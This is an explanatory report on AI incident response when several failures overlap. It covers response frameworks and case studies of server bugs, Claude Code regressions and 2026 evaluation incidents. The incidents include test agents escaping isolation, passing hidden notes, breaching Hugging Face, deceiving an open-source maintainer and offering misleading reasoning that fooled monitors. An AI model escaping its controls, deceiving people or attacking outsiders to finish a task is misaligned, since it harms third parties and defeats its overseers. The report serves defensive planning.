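# Planning incident response for several simultaneous AI failures

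## How AI incident response works and why it usually assumes one failure

AI incident response is the organised work of detecting, limiting and repairing the damage when an AI system causes harm, comes under attack or stops working. Any such event is an AI incident. Cybersecurity teams originally developed most of its methods to deal with intrusions and stolen data, and AI incident planners have largely adapted them.

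For a US government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a body of companies that build the most advanced models, distinguished incident response from information sharing and incident reporting. In its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), incident response is the real-time work of containing a problem and recovering from it. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, and incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after the event. The FMF warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond.

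Most AI playbooks describe how to handle one incident of one type. What these plans contain determines how badly they serve an organisation facing two or more incidents at once. This is easier to judge after following an ordinary response from start to finish.

### Four kinds of failure

Model misbehaviour is harmful or unintended conduct by the model itself, which can happen without an attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, gives a mild example in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), in which an assistant closes a curtain because its user said "thanks". The same fault would be serious in an agent (a model that can act through other software) with access to a company's bank account.

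Misuse is the deliberate use of a working model to do harm, such as when a criminal uses one to write malware that keeps changing its form to escape detection. An infrastructure compromise is unauthorised access to the computers, accounts, data or software a model depends on. CoSAI gives the example of an intruder who exploits a software flaw to become an administrator of a recommendation system. A provider outage is the loss or serious slowing of a model service or of a supplier it depends on. For example, a clinic's note-taking tool can stop because the company that hosts its model has lost power at a data centre.

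CoSAI instead groups incidents by line of attack and area of impact, using five categories: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. These suit investigators, but the four kinds above are more useful to planners because they show whom to call. Misbehaviour needs people who understand the model, misuse needs people who can trace and block accounts, and an outage may not need anyone from security.

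Responsibility is also split between companies. A developer trains a model and usually serves it to others, and a deployer uses someone else's model in its own product or work. CoSAI makes developers and hosts responsible for the model's robustness, safety training and standard guardrails, and for the security of the computers that run it. Deployers manage the prompts and data they feed to the model, filter outputs in their own applications and watch for incidents. Neither side has all the controls. A deployer can cut a model off from its customer records but cannot retrain it. The developer can withdraw the model from everyone, but may not know which deployers' customers will suffer as a result.

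### One incident from start to finish

The usual account of the response cycle comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), known as SP 800-61r3, sets out the current version for cybersecurity. CoSAI adapted it to AI.

Suppose a travel company runs a customer-service agent on a developer's model and lets the agent issue refunds. After the developer updates the model, the agent starts refunding customers who only asked about their bookings. This is model misbehaviour, because no attacker caused it.

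CoSAI recommends that the company prepare by keeping an inventory of its models with an owner for each, deciding in advance who may declare an incident and at what threshold, and logging prompts, outputs, model versions and the agent's use of other software. Logs matter more for AI systems than for ordinary programs because a model can answer the same input differently each time, so an investigator without the original output may never be able to reproduce the fault.

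Staff might detect an incident from a jump in the day's refunds, a puzzled customer or an alert from the developer. They then triage it by checking that it is real, estimating how many customers and how much data it affects, and giving it a priority. Nelson and colleagues suggest several factors for setting the priority, including the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, and how hard recovery will be.

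Containment stops an incident from spreading before responders fix its cause. For an agent, CoSAI recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions, so the travel company would disable the refund function but let the agent keep answering questions. It could also return to the earlier model if the developer still offers it. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before either step, because containment can destroy evidence. Nelson and colleagues add that responders should consider how long each measure is meant to last; they may have to remove an emergency workaround within hours.

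The next steps are eradication, which removes the cause, and recovery, which restores the service. The developer may need to patch or retrain the model. The travel company can rewrite its instructions to the agent and limit the size of refunds, then test the changes and restore the function in stages under closer monitoring. CoSAI calls for a review within one to two weeks of resolution that sets out a timeline of events, avoids assigning blame, and names an owner for each improvement.

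### What a playbook contains and who may take a model offline

A playbook is a written procedure for responding to one type of incident. CoSAI gives it six parts. The playbook for the refund agent would describe the incident type (an agent acting outside its instructions), the signs that reveal it, and the criteria for judging its severity. It would then provide a checklist of containment steps, the technical procedure for eradication and recovery, and a communication plan with message templates that managers have already approved.

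Somebody also needs the authority to carry out the steps. CoSAI offers a sample division of roles for each organisation to adapt, in which the person with final authority is "accountable" and whoever does the work is "responsible".

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
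| Investigate the fault | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Speak to outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the review | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The incident commander has authority over the response to one incident and therefore decides whether to take the model offline. An engineer carries out the decision, and the lawyers can advise but not veto. All four roles are in one organisation, so when a deployer's problem lies in the developer's model, the deployer's commander can only disconnect the deployer's own product.

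The matrix also works only when there is one commander. If the travel company had a second incident on the same model, with a second commander, two people would have final authority over the same switch.

### When incidents count as simultaneous

Disaster researchers define simultaneous disasters in a way that also fits simultaneous AI failures. *Two-stage stochastic formulation for relief operations with multiple agencies in simultaneous disasters* uses a definition from the operations researchers Xuan Vinh Doan and Duncan Shaw, in which the disasters overlap in time, may lie far apart, and "make demands of the same pool of resources". In 2020, for example, Louisiana faced two hurricanes within 36 hours while it was already managing the COVID-19 pandemic.

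In AI, simultaneous incidents are incidents that overlap in time and draw on the same people, tools or authority. Suppose a thief steals one of the travel company's access keys while the refund investigation is still open. The incidents are simultaneous if the same engineer must trace the thief and study the agent's logs, even if they have nothing else in common, but the company has two ordinary incidents if separate teams with separate tools and managers handle them. The definition doesn't depend on cause, unlike that of a compound event, in which hazards or conditions combine to produce the harm.

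Shared resources also make the problem measurable. *Resource allocation when planning for simultaneous disasters* (Doan and Shaw, 2019) models a country that must divide scarce national resources among eight cities during three disasters. One of its models estimates the risk of missing performance targets with the resources available. Another calculates the resources needed to meet the targets. An AI company could make both calculations for its own engineers.

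There is some evidence that plans for a single disaster work poorly when several happen at once. *Multi-period model for disaster management in simultaneous disasters* reports numerical experiments on where to store relief supplies, which suppliers to use and how to distribute aid. Planning for single disasters led to worse performance when disasters were simultaneous. Engineers cannot be stockpiled like relief supplies, but the same problem arises with any scarce resource, because a plan that gives the whole pool to one emergency leaves nothing for the next.

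### How far existing plans assume a single failure

NIST's general guide counts against the idea that plans assume one failure, because a company that followed it would already be managing its incidents together. Nelson and colleagues say incident management means overseeing the responses to all incidents and shifting priorities and resources as needed. Because resources are limited, they tell organisations not to handle incidents first come, first served. They suggest a lead for each incident and recommend tracking every open one, so that managers can see which needs more staff or a new strategy. They also distinguish escalation, which adds resources or time, from elevation, which brings in more senior management. Large organisations may run several response teams, which should belong to one coordinated body and share information.

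The advice reflects a change in workload since NIST published the previous edition in 2012. Incidents were relatively rare then, and teams usually finished with them within a day or two. By 2025 incidents were frequent and recovery often took weeks or months, so a team will sometimes face a new intrusion before it has finished with the last.

Although its advice could apply more widely, the guide covers only cybersecurity incidents, meaning events that jeopardise information or systems without lawful authority, or that violate the law, security rules or acceptable-use policies. Misuse often qualifies, since it tends to break a developer's terms of use. The refund agent probably does not, because nobody has broken in or broken a rule. NIST calls a power failure at a provider an "adverse event", but the guide deals only with adverse cybersecurity events. Much model misbehaviour and many outages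 would therefore be missing from the list of incidents that managers rank. Nelson and colleagues do go beyond cybersecurity in two places, where they ask organisations to weigh other risks, including AI, in incident decisions and to keep business continuity plans consistent with incident response plans.

The guide also treats incidents mainly as competing for staff and time. It suggests ranking them by how critical the system is, how far the attacker has got, and how recoverable the damage looks. These factors assess each incident separately, so they don't account for how the team's response to one incident affects another.

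CoSAI's sample playbooks fit the single-failure description much better. Each of the six covers one kind of attack, such as poisoned training data, false entries in an agent's memory or the abuse of cloud credentials. Even the playbook for "multi-channel" prompt injection, an attack that feeds a model hostile instructions, deals with one channel at a time. After detecting the attack, the responder determines which of three channels carried it. If the instructions came from a user, the responder quarantines the session. If they came from a retrieved web document, the responder tightens filtering, and if someone planted them in the agent's configuration, the responder takes the agent offline. As written, each pass through the playbook leads to only one of these remedies, so an attacker who used two channels together would face only one of the two remedies needed.

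The playbook was written this way by choice, and its format would allow a response to several failures at once. The samples use CACAO, an OASIS standard for machine-readable playbooks. According to CoSAI, a CACAO playbook can run steps in parallel, call other playbooks and carry scores for priority, severity and impact. A planner could therefore write a master playbook that launches the procedures for a misbehaving agent and a stolen key at the same time. However, whatever follows the parallel steps would have to wait for the slowest one to finish. The standard also lists no step type for settling a conflict between two branches, such as when one shuts the agent down and the other keeps it running to gather evidence.

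Developers' own commitments tend to be less detailed than either guide. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's safety policy 50% for its escalation procedures. The policy listed three scenarios separately: a pause in training because a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, a security incident involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a severe jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) or other vulnerability in a model already in use. Anthropic promised to develop procedures for such scenarios and to run exercises. The quoted commitment did not cover two of them happening together, although a thief who stole a model's weights might well publish a jailbreak for it the same week. Anthropic may have gone further since the assessment.

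In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied events in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and that there was no clear threshold for starting an emergency response, even to a single incident. They recommend defined escalation protocols, regular exercises and containment measures that are quick and flexible. Managers who cannot tell when one incident becomes an emergency also have little basis for ranking simultaneous incidents.

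Research on critical infrastructure shows similar gaps. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI security in that field, finds that existing work typically treats AI incidents as technical failures or governance risks and proposes separate remedies, such as monitoring, fallbacks or quarantine procedures. It argues that operators need a single coordinated response that includes isolating the faulty model, preserving evidence, working with suppliers, meeting legal duties and keeping the service running. Late or badly coordinated intervention can let a failure keep spreading from system to system.

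Practitioners seem to consider incident response planning cost-effective, but not a top priority in AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The group ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but left them out of its ten most important priorities. It ranked incident sharing second for importance.

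*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters, and that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. A common classification could help officials compare an AI incident with a flood, but they would still need a way to decide how to divide their staff between the two.

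The claim that AI incident response usually assumes one failure is therefore only partly true. Organisations have sound general advice on sharing people among several cybersecurity incidents, but the AI plans reviewed here do not list all four kinds of failure together or check whether the response to one incident affects another.

### Attacks on AI, harm caused by AI, and events that are both

NIST has started work that could close part of this gap. The US government's AI Action Plan tasked the institute, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with bringing AI into incident response standards and practice. At the workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed dividing the field in two.

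"AI under attack" covers incidents in which an adversary compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems that the AI enables or creates. Examples include prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning and intrusions into the cloud services that a model runs on. This working definition comes from the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a US government guide from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. "AI-induced incidents" are harms that result from the use or failure of AI, apart from any compromise of its security. Examples include a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and one that encourages a user's delusions.

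Three of the four kinds of failure fit clearly into this scheme. Infrastructure compromise is an attack on AI, while misuse and model misbehaviour are AI-induced. The classification of a provider outage depends on its cause. A hostile flood of requests is an attack on a model's availability, whereas a broken cooling system is at most an operational failure, and would count as AI-induced only if it caused the kind of harm NIST has in mind.

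NIST planned two workstreams, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and another to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. Both are overdue, but separate guidance may encourage companies to keep separate teams, even though some events will involve both an attack on AI and misuse or malfunction.

At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described three roles AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim, a deceiver (a more convincing phishing tool, for example) or a force multiplier that carries out an attacker's campaign by itself. Only the victim role fits the working definition, but teams that use NIST's guide must also respond when an AI system attacks their ordinary computers. Nelson left open what guidance would suit them.

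Such an attack took place two months later, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. For OpenAI, this was both model misbehaviour and an infrastructure compromise, so it fits both of NIST's categories. For Hugging Face, it was an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it did not know which model powered the agent. OpenAI identified its own models the following week.

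Raunak and Cihon's definitions partly settle who is responsible for an event of this sort. They count harm that follows from a compromise of an AI system's security as an attack on AI, because their other category excludes it. If someone poisons a medical model's training data and the model then gives dangerous advice, the cybersecurity workstream covers the incident. But a company's security team may be unable to judge the advice or work out which patients acted on it. Raunak and Cihon don't say who is responsible for the reverse case, in which a model's own behavior compromises a system.

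A company therefore has to choose one in its own plan. A reasonable default is to give the event to whoever can carry out the first containment step, with the other team supplying specialists. This follows the logic of CoSAI's matrix, where the person accountable for the incident also decides whether the model goes offline. But it is a judgement, and no record of AI incidents supports it. It also doesn't work for systems outside the company's control. Hugging Face's responders could close off their own systems, but the models attacking them belonged to someone else.

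## Recorded cases in which AI failures overlapped

Few organisations publish dated accounts of AI failures that overlapped. The most detailed come from Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and describe events between August 2025 and July 2026. These accounts cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so they can't be used to estimate how often failures overlap. They do show how long people took to work out how many things had gone wrong. Playbooks for a single type of incident are written as if responders already know this.

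### Three server bugs at Anthropic, August to September 2025

In late summer 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three unrelated bugs in the systems that run the models, all of which were active in the last week of August.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic kept for requests with a context window of a million tokens. A context window is the text a model can consider at once, and a token is a word or part of one. The share of misdirected requests was 0.8% at first, according to the reading notes of snowan, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. On 29 August, a change in how the system spread requests across servers misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according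 to the software news site InfoQ (2025).

These averages understate what some people experienced. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a condensed copy of Anthropic's own account, the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request would probably go there too. One person could get poor answers all day while a colleague noticed nothing. On Google's cloud platform, fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude were misrouted.

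A separate misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing among the most likely ones. From 25 August, the misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear.

The remaining bug affected the next step, in which the server used a fast, approximate method to narrow the choice to the most probable tokens. A code change released on 25 or 26 August exposed a dormant fault in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for the TPUs, and the selection sometimes went wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running log of the incident, describes the number of affected requests only as "some".

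| Bug | Models and dates | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | Poorer answers, often repeatedly for the same user |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, 26 August to 5 September; also Opus 3 | Poorer answers |

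All three bugs affected Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 2 September, a period that included the routing error's worst day. Opus 4.1 users would have had four days of degraded service and then normal service. Anthropic said the symptoms differed by platform and appeared at different rates, so the reports "didn't point to any single cause".

Anthropic's count of the bugs changed as it investigated. On 9 September it announced that it had found and resolved two bugs and was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. Neither bug, as described, matches the output corruption, which had affected Opus 4.1 and which Anthropic had rolled back a week earlier. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the compiler bug. The full list of three bugs appeared in the postmortem on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

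In *Anthropic*, the programmer Willison quotes the company's explanation of why its evaluations missed the bugs. The evaluations did not capture the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September and finished releasing the fix by 18 September. After rolling back the faulty TPU setting, it added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

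The episode doesn't fit neatly into the four kinds of failure. A deployer whose product suddenly started writing in Thai would reasonably have suspected model misbehaviour, but the fault was in the servers. Nobody had broken in, and the service was neither down nor slow. A deployer therefore needs a way to log degraded output as an incident before deciding what kind of failure it is.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

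About six months later, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, this time in the product built around the models. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Long pauses had made the program look frozen, and internal tests suggested that quality would fall only slightly. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. The change was deliberate and worked as designed, so a search for bugs would not have found it.

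On 26 March, engineers introduced a bug while trying to make it quicker and cheaper for users to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The new code was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning from the session once, but it did so again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing, and became forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also stopped the servers from reusing text they had already processed. Anthropic believes this explains why other users complained that their usage limits were running out too fast, which had looked like a separate problem.

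Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction that told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one of them with the instruction, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

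Only the effort setting and the deletion bug overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. But the investigation covered the whole period, and someone who came back on 17 April to check whether the fix had worked would have encountered a new fault. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

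The deletion bug passed human and automated code review as well as several layers of testing. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Confirming the cause took more than a week. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the surrounding repositories to review, but Opus 4.6 did not.

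People outside Anthropic did some of the diagnosis. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing code straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it described closely matched those she had found.

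As in 2025, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it, the evaluations were too narrow, and several causes combined to produce a confusing set of complaints. The character test added in 2025 would probably not have helped, because it checked for a symptom of an earlier bug, but Claude Code was now writing fluent text that showed poor judgement.

The 2026 remedies more directly address why staff could not see the faults. Anthropic promised that more employees would use the exact public version, that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), and that it would release risky changes gradually. Gradual release should make overlapping faults easier to separate if the company also staggers the releases. If two changes reach the same users in the same week, their effects will still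 be hard to tell apart.

The investigation also overlapped with an urgent company-wide effort to strengthen security, which Anthropic began in early April and described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company has not said that this slowed the work on Claude Code. A planner should still record such commitments, because they leave fewer people available for the next incident.

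### Two failures taken for one, July 2024

The best-known case of two separate failures being mistaken for one did not involve AI. On the evening of 18 July 2024, US time, a configuration change disabled part of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the central United States. A few hours later, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Both failures affected Microsoft's customers and disrupted flights that night, so many people took them for one Microsoft outage.

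The Azure outage and the computer crashes had separate causes and needed different repairs. Microsoft could restore the Azure region centrally, but many of the crashed computers needed someone to restart them by hand and delete the bad file. A company that blamed Azure for both problems would have waited for a recovery that could not fix its own computers.

### One chain of events handled in pieces, May to July 2026

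In the months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, different staff at OpenAI saw parts of one problem and mistakenly dealt with them separately.

OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to May 2026, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to isolated test machines. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders linked the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

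Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had built another message board and found another way onto the internet, and by 13 July they had compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

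The 5 July response fixed an outage and a compromise but not their common cause, the agents' own conduct. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet staff had seen the board twice, in late May and on 27 June. The company had enough information to connect the events, but it was spread across teams. A log of open incidents and unexplained observations, searchable by affected system, would have shown three entries for Artifactory by 5 July.

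The same delay then occurred between the two companies. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate its own evaluations, but there was still no sign of a link to the intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. These matches showed that the two cases were connected.

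A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four services during the incident.

Until then, Hugging Face's responders did not know whose model they faced, so they could not rule out deliberate misuse by a person. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The team switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. For this task, the blocked requests had the same effect on the responders as an outage of the commercial models would have had.

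OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour does not always fit its safety or security categories. It is writing rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response and who may stop an evaluation. Such rules might have sent the 27 June alert to people who understood model behaviour, as well as to the security staff on call.

### A test that became another organisation's security incident, July 2026

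UK AISI had a similar incident days after OpenAI's disclosure, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

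AISI saw this as model misbehaviour, but the project's maintainer had to deal with what looked like an attempted attack by a stranger, without knowing that a model in a government test was responsible. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reading the agent's record within minutes. AISI declared a security incident, stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert.

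That contained the source but did not remove what the agents had left outside AISI. Some had left accounts and files on GitHub, which hosted the project, and later agents in the same set of tests had found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the material and notify the users the model had approached, and it also contacted other affected parties. Mythos 5 had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI staff checked all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. A plan for this kind of event needs contacts at outside platforms and a record of everything an agent has created there, because the commander cannot remove this material alone.

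AISI found several contributing causes. The agent persisted with a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in its instructions led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told it not to use the open internet or deceive real people. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The faulty instructions do not explain all of the misbehavior, which also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

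By October, AISI no longer gave models internet access by default in cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is now adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

### Several investigations in the same weeks

Anthropic was already investigating its own models when the AISI runs went wrong. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had prompted Anthropic to check its past cybersecurity evaluations for the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a model had reached the internet from a test environment supplied by a partner company and broken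 into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the partner and the three organisations on 27 July, the day before AISI found its own incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all responding to models that had attacked outsiders during tests. Mythos 5 was involved in both the Anthropic and AISI cases, so Anthropic's specialists in that model had two sets of events to explain. The company published an assessment of its own incidents first, then one of AISI's on 23 October. These dates do not show that one investigation delayed the other.

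All three organisations also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. OpenAI engaged both METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Developers that plan to rely on outside reviewers should ask them what they would do if several clients needed them in the same month.

One developer's disclosure can help another find incidents of its own. Anthropic started its review within two days of OpenAI's announcement and found attacks that two of the three victims had not detected; it was still trying to reach the third. One incident dated from April. A developer's response plan could include checking its own systems whenever a competitor discloses a failure that it might share.

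### Why one explanation is not enough

Anthropic's first diagnosis of its three incidents was partly wrong. The partner's test environment had an open internet connection that neither company knew about, but the prompts told Claude it had no internet access. In July Anthropic judged the events closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because Claude had written that it believed the real systems were part of a simulation.

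After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement. It concluded that the models had also misbehaved, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and acting recklessly to finish their task. The company had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence edited. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection was a cause, but it did not explain why the model kept going.

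The number of incidents was also wrong, because the first scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and found no other incidents as severe.

Tests at AISI give another reason to distrust a model's explanation of its own behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other developers gave similar results.

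A model's stated reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as investigators. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. Responders should therefore start with what a model did and treat its stated reasons as claims to check.

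The cases also suggest some triage checks. Responders should sort complaints by model, platform, product version and date before looking for a cause, because these details distinguished the bugs of 2025 from one another. They should also compare the complaints with a dated list of every recent change, including deliberate ones such as the lower effort setting. When two incidents look unrelated, responders can search both for shared credentials, accounts and addresses, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same intruder.

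After finding one cause, a team should ask which reports it leaves unexplained. Anthropic did something like this on 9 September 2025, when it announced two fixes and kept watching complaints about Opus 4.1. These checks are based on a handful of cases read in hindsight. No one has measured whether they speed up diagnosis, and they take staff time that containment may need more urgently. The team at AISI, for example, ended every run within an hour and worked out the causes over the following months.

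None of these public cases combines all four kinds of failure. OpenAI's comes closest, with model misbehaviour, an infrastructure compromise and an outage of an internal service, but it involved no deliberate misuse by a person, and OpenAI's customers lost no service.

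## Deciding which combinations to prepare for

Four kinds of failure can combine into six pairs, four triples and one set of all four. A large company could write a playbook for each of these 11 combinations, but accounting for order and timing would require many more. A break-in during an outage needs a different response from an outage during a break-in, and counting each order separately gives 60 sequences. If each later failure can begin while staff are diagnosing, containing or recovering from the one before it, there are 900 cases. That count still leaves out two failures of the same kind, such as the two sets of misbehaviour by Mythos 5 that Anthropic's specialists had to explain in July 2026.

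Planners can't write 900 plans, so they have to choose which combinations to prepare for. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) similarly calls a complete list of AI harms intractable and recommends, among other methods, studying how a system's properties interact. Natural hazard researchers have worked on combinations for longer, and have ways to sort them and map how one hazard affects another. Defence and emergency planners have a method that depends much less on guessing the right combination.

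### Four types of compound event

In 2020 the climate scientist Jakob Zscheischler and colleagues published *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, which sorts combinations into four types. The weather examples below come from a presentation of the typology, *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, by Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues. The AI counterparts are analogies, and nobody has tested whether the typology helps AI responders.

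In a preconditioned event, an existing condition makes a hazard more harmful. In 2010, a warm winter and early spring caused maple trees in the north-eastern United States to leaf early, and a May frost then damaged the young leaves. An AI example is UK AISI's July 2026 test, in which internet access was already open and filters were already disabled when Mythos 5 began to misbehave.

In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards together produce the harm, usually in one place. For example, a single low-pressure system can bring heavy rain to two river catchments and a storm surge to the coast they drain into. Similarly, the three server bugs in late August 2025 degraded Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time, although no single event caused them.

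A temporally compounding event is a succession of hazards. For example, repeated heavy rain over a few weeks can raise Lago Maggiore, a lake on the Swiss-Italian border, until it floods. Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 followed this pattern: a new fault appeared soon after Anthropic had fixed the previous one.

Spatially compounding events involve hazards in several connected places whose effects add up. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can bring drought to North America, north-east Brazil and South Africa, causing maize harvests to fail in all three. For AI, the connection is more likely to be a shared supplier. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three developers involved the same testing company.

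The boundaries between the types are soft, and the typology allows for events that fit more than one. It is still useful to a planner because different types suggest different precautions. A company can remove a dangerous precondition before an incident, leave time between software releases, and find out which of its suppliers depend on the same provider.

### How disruption spreads

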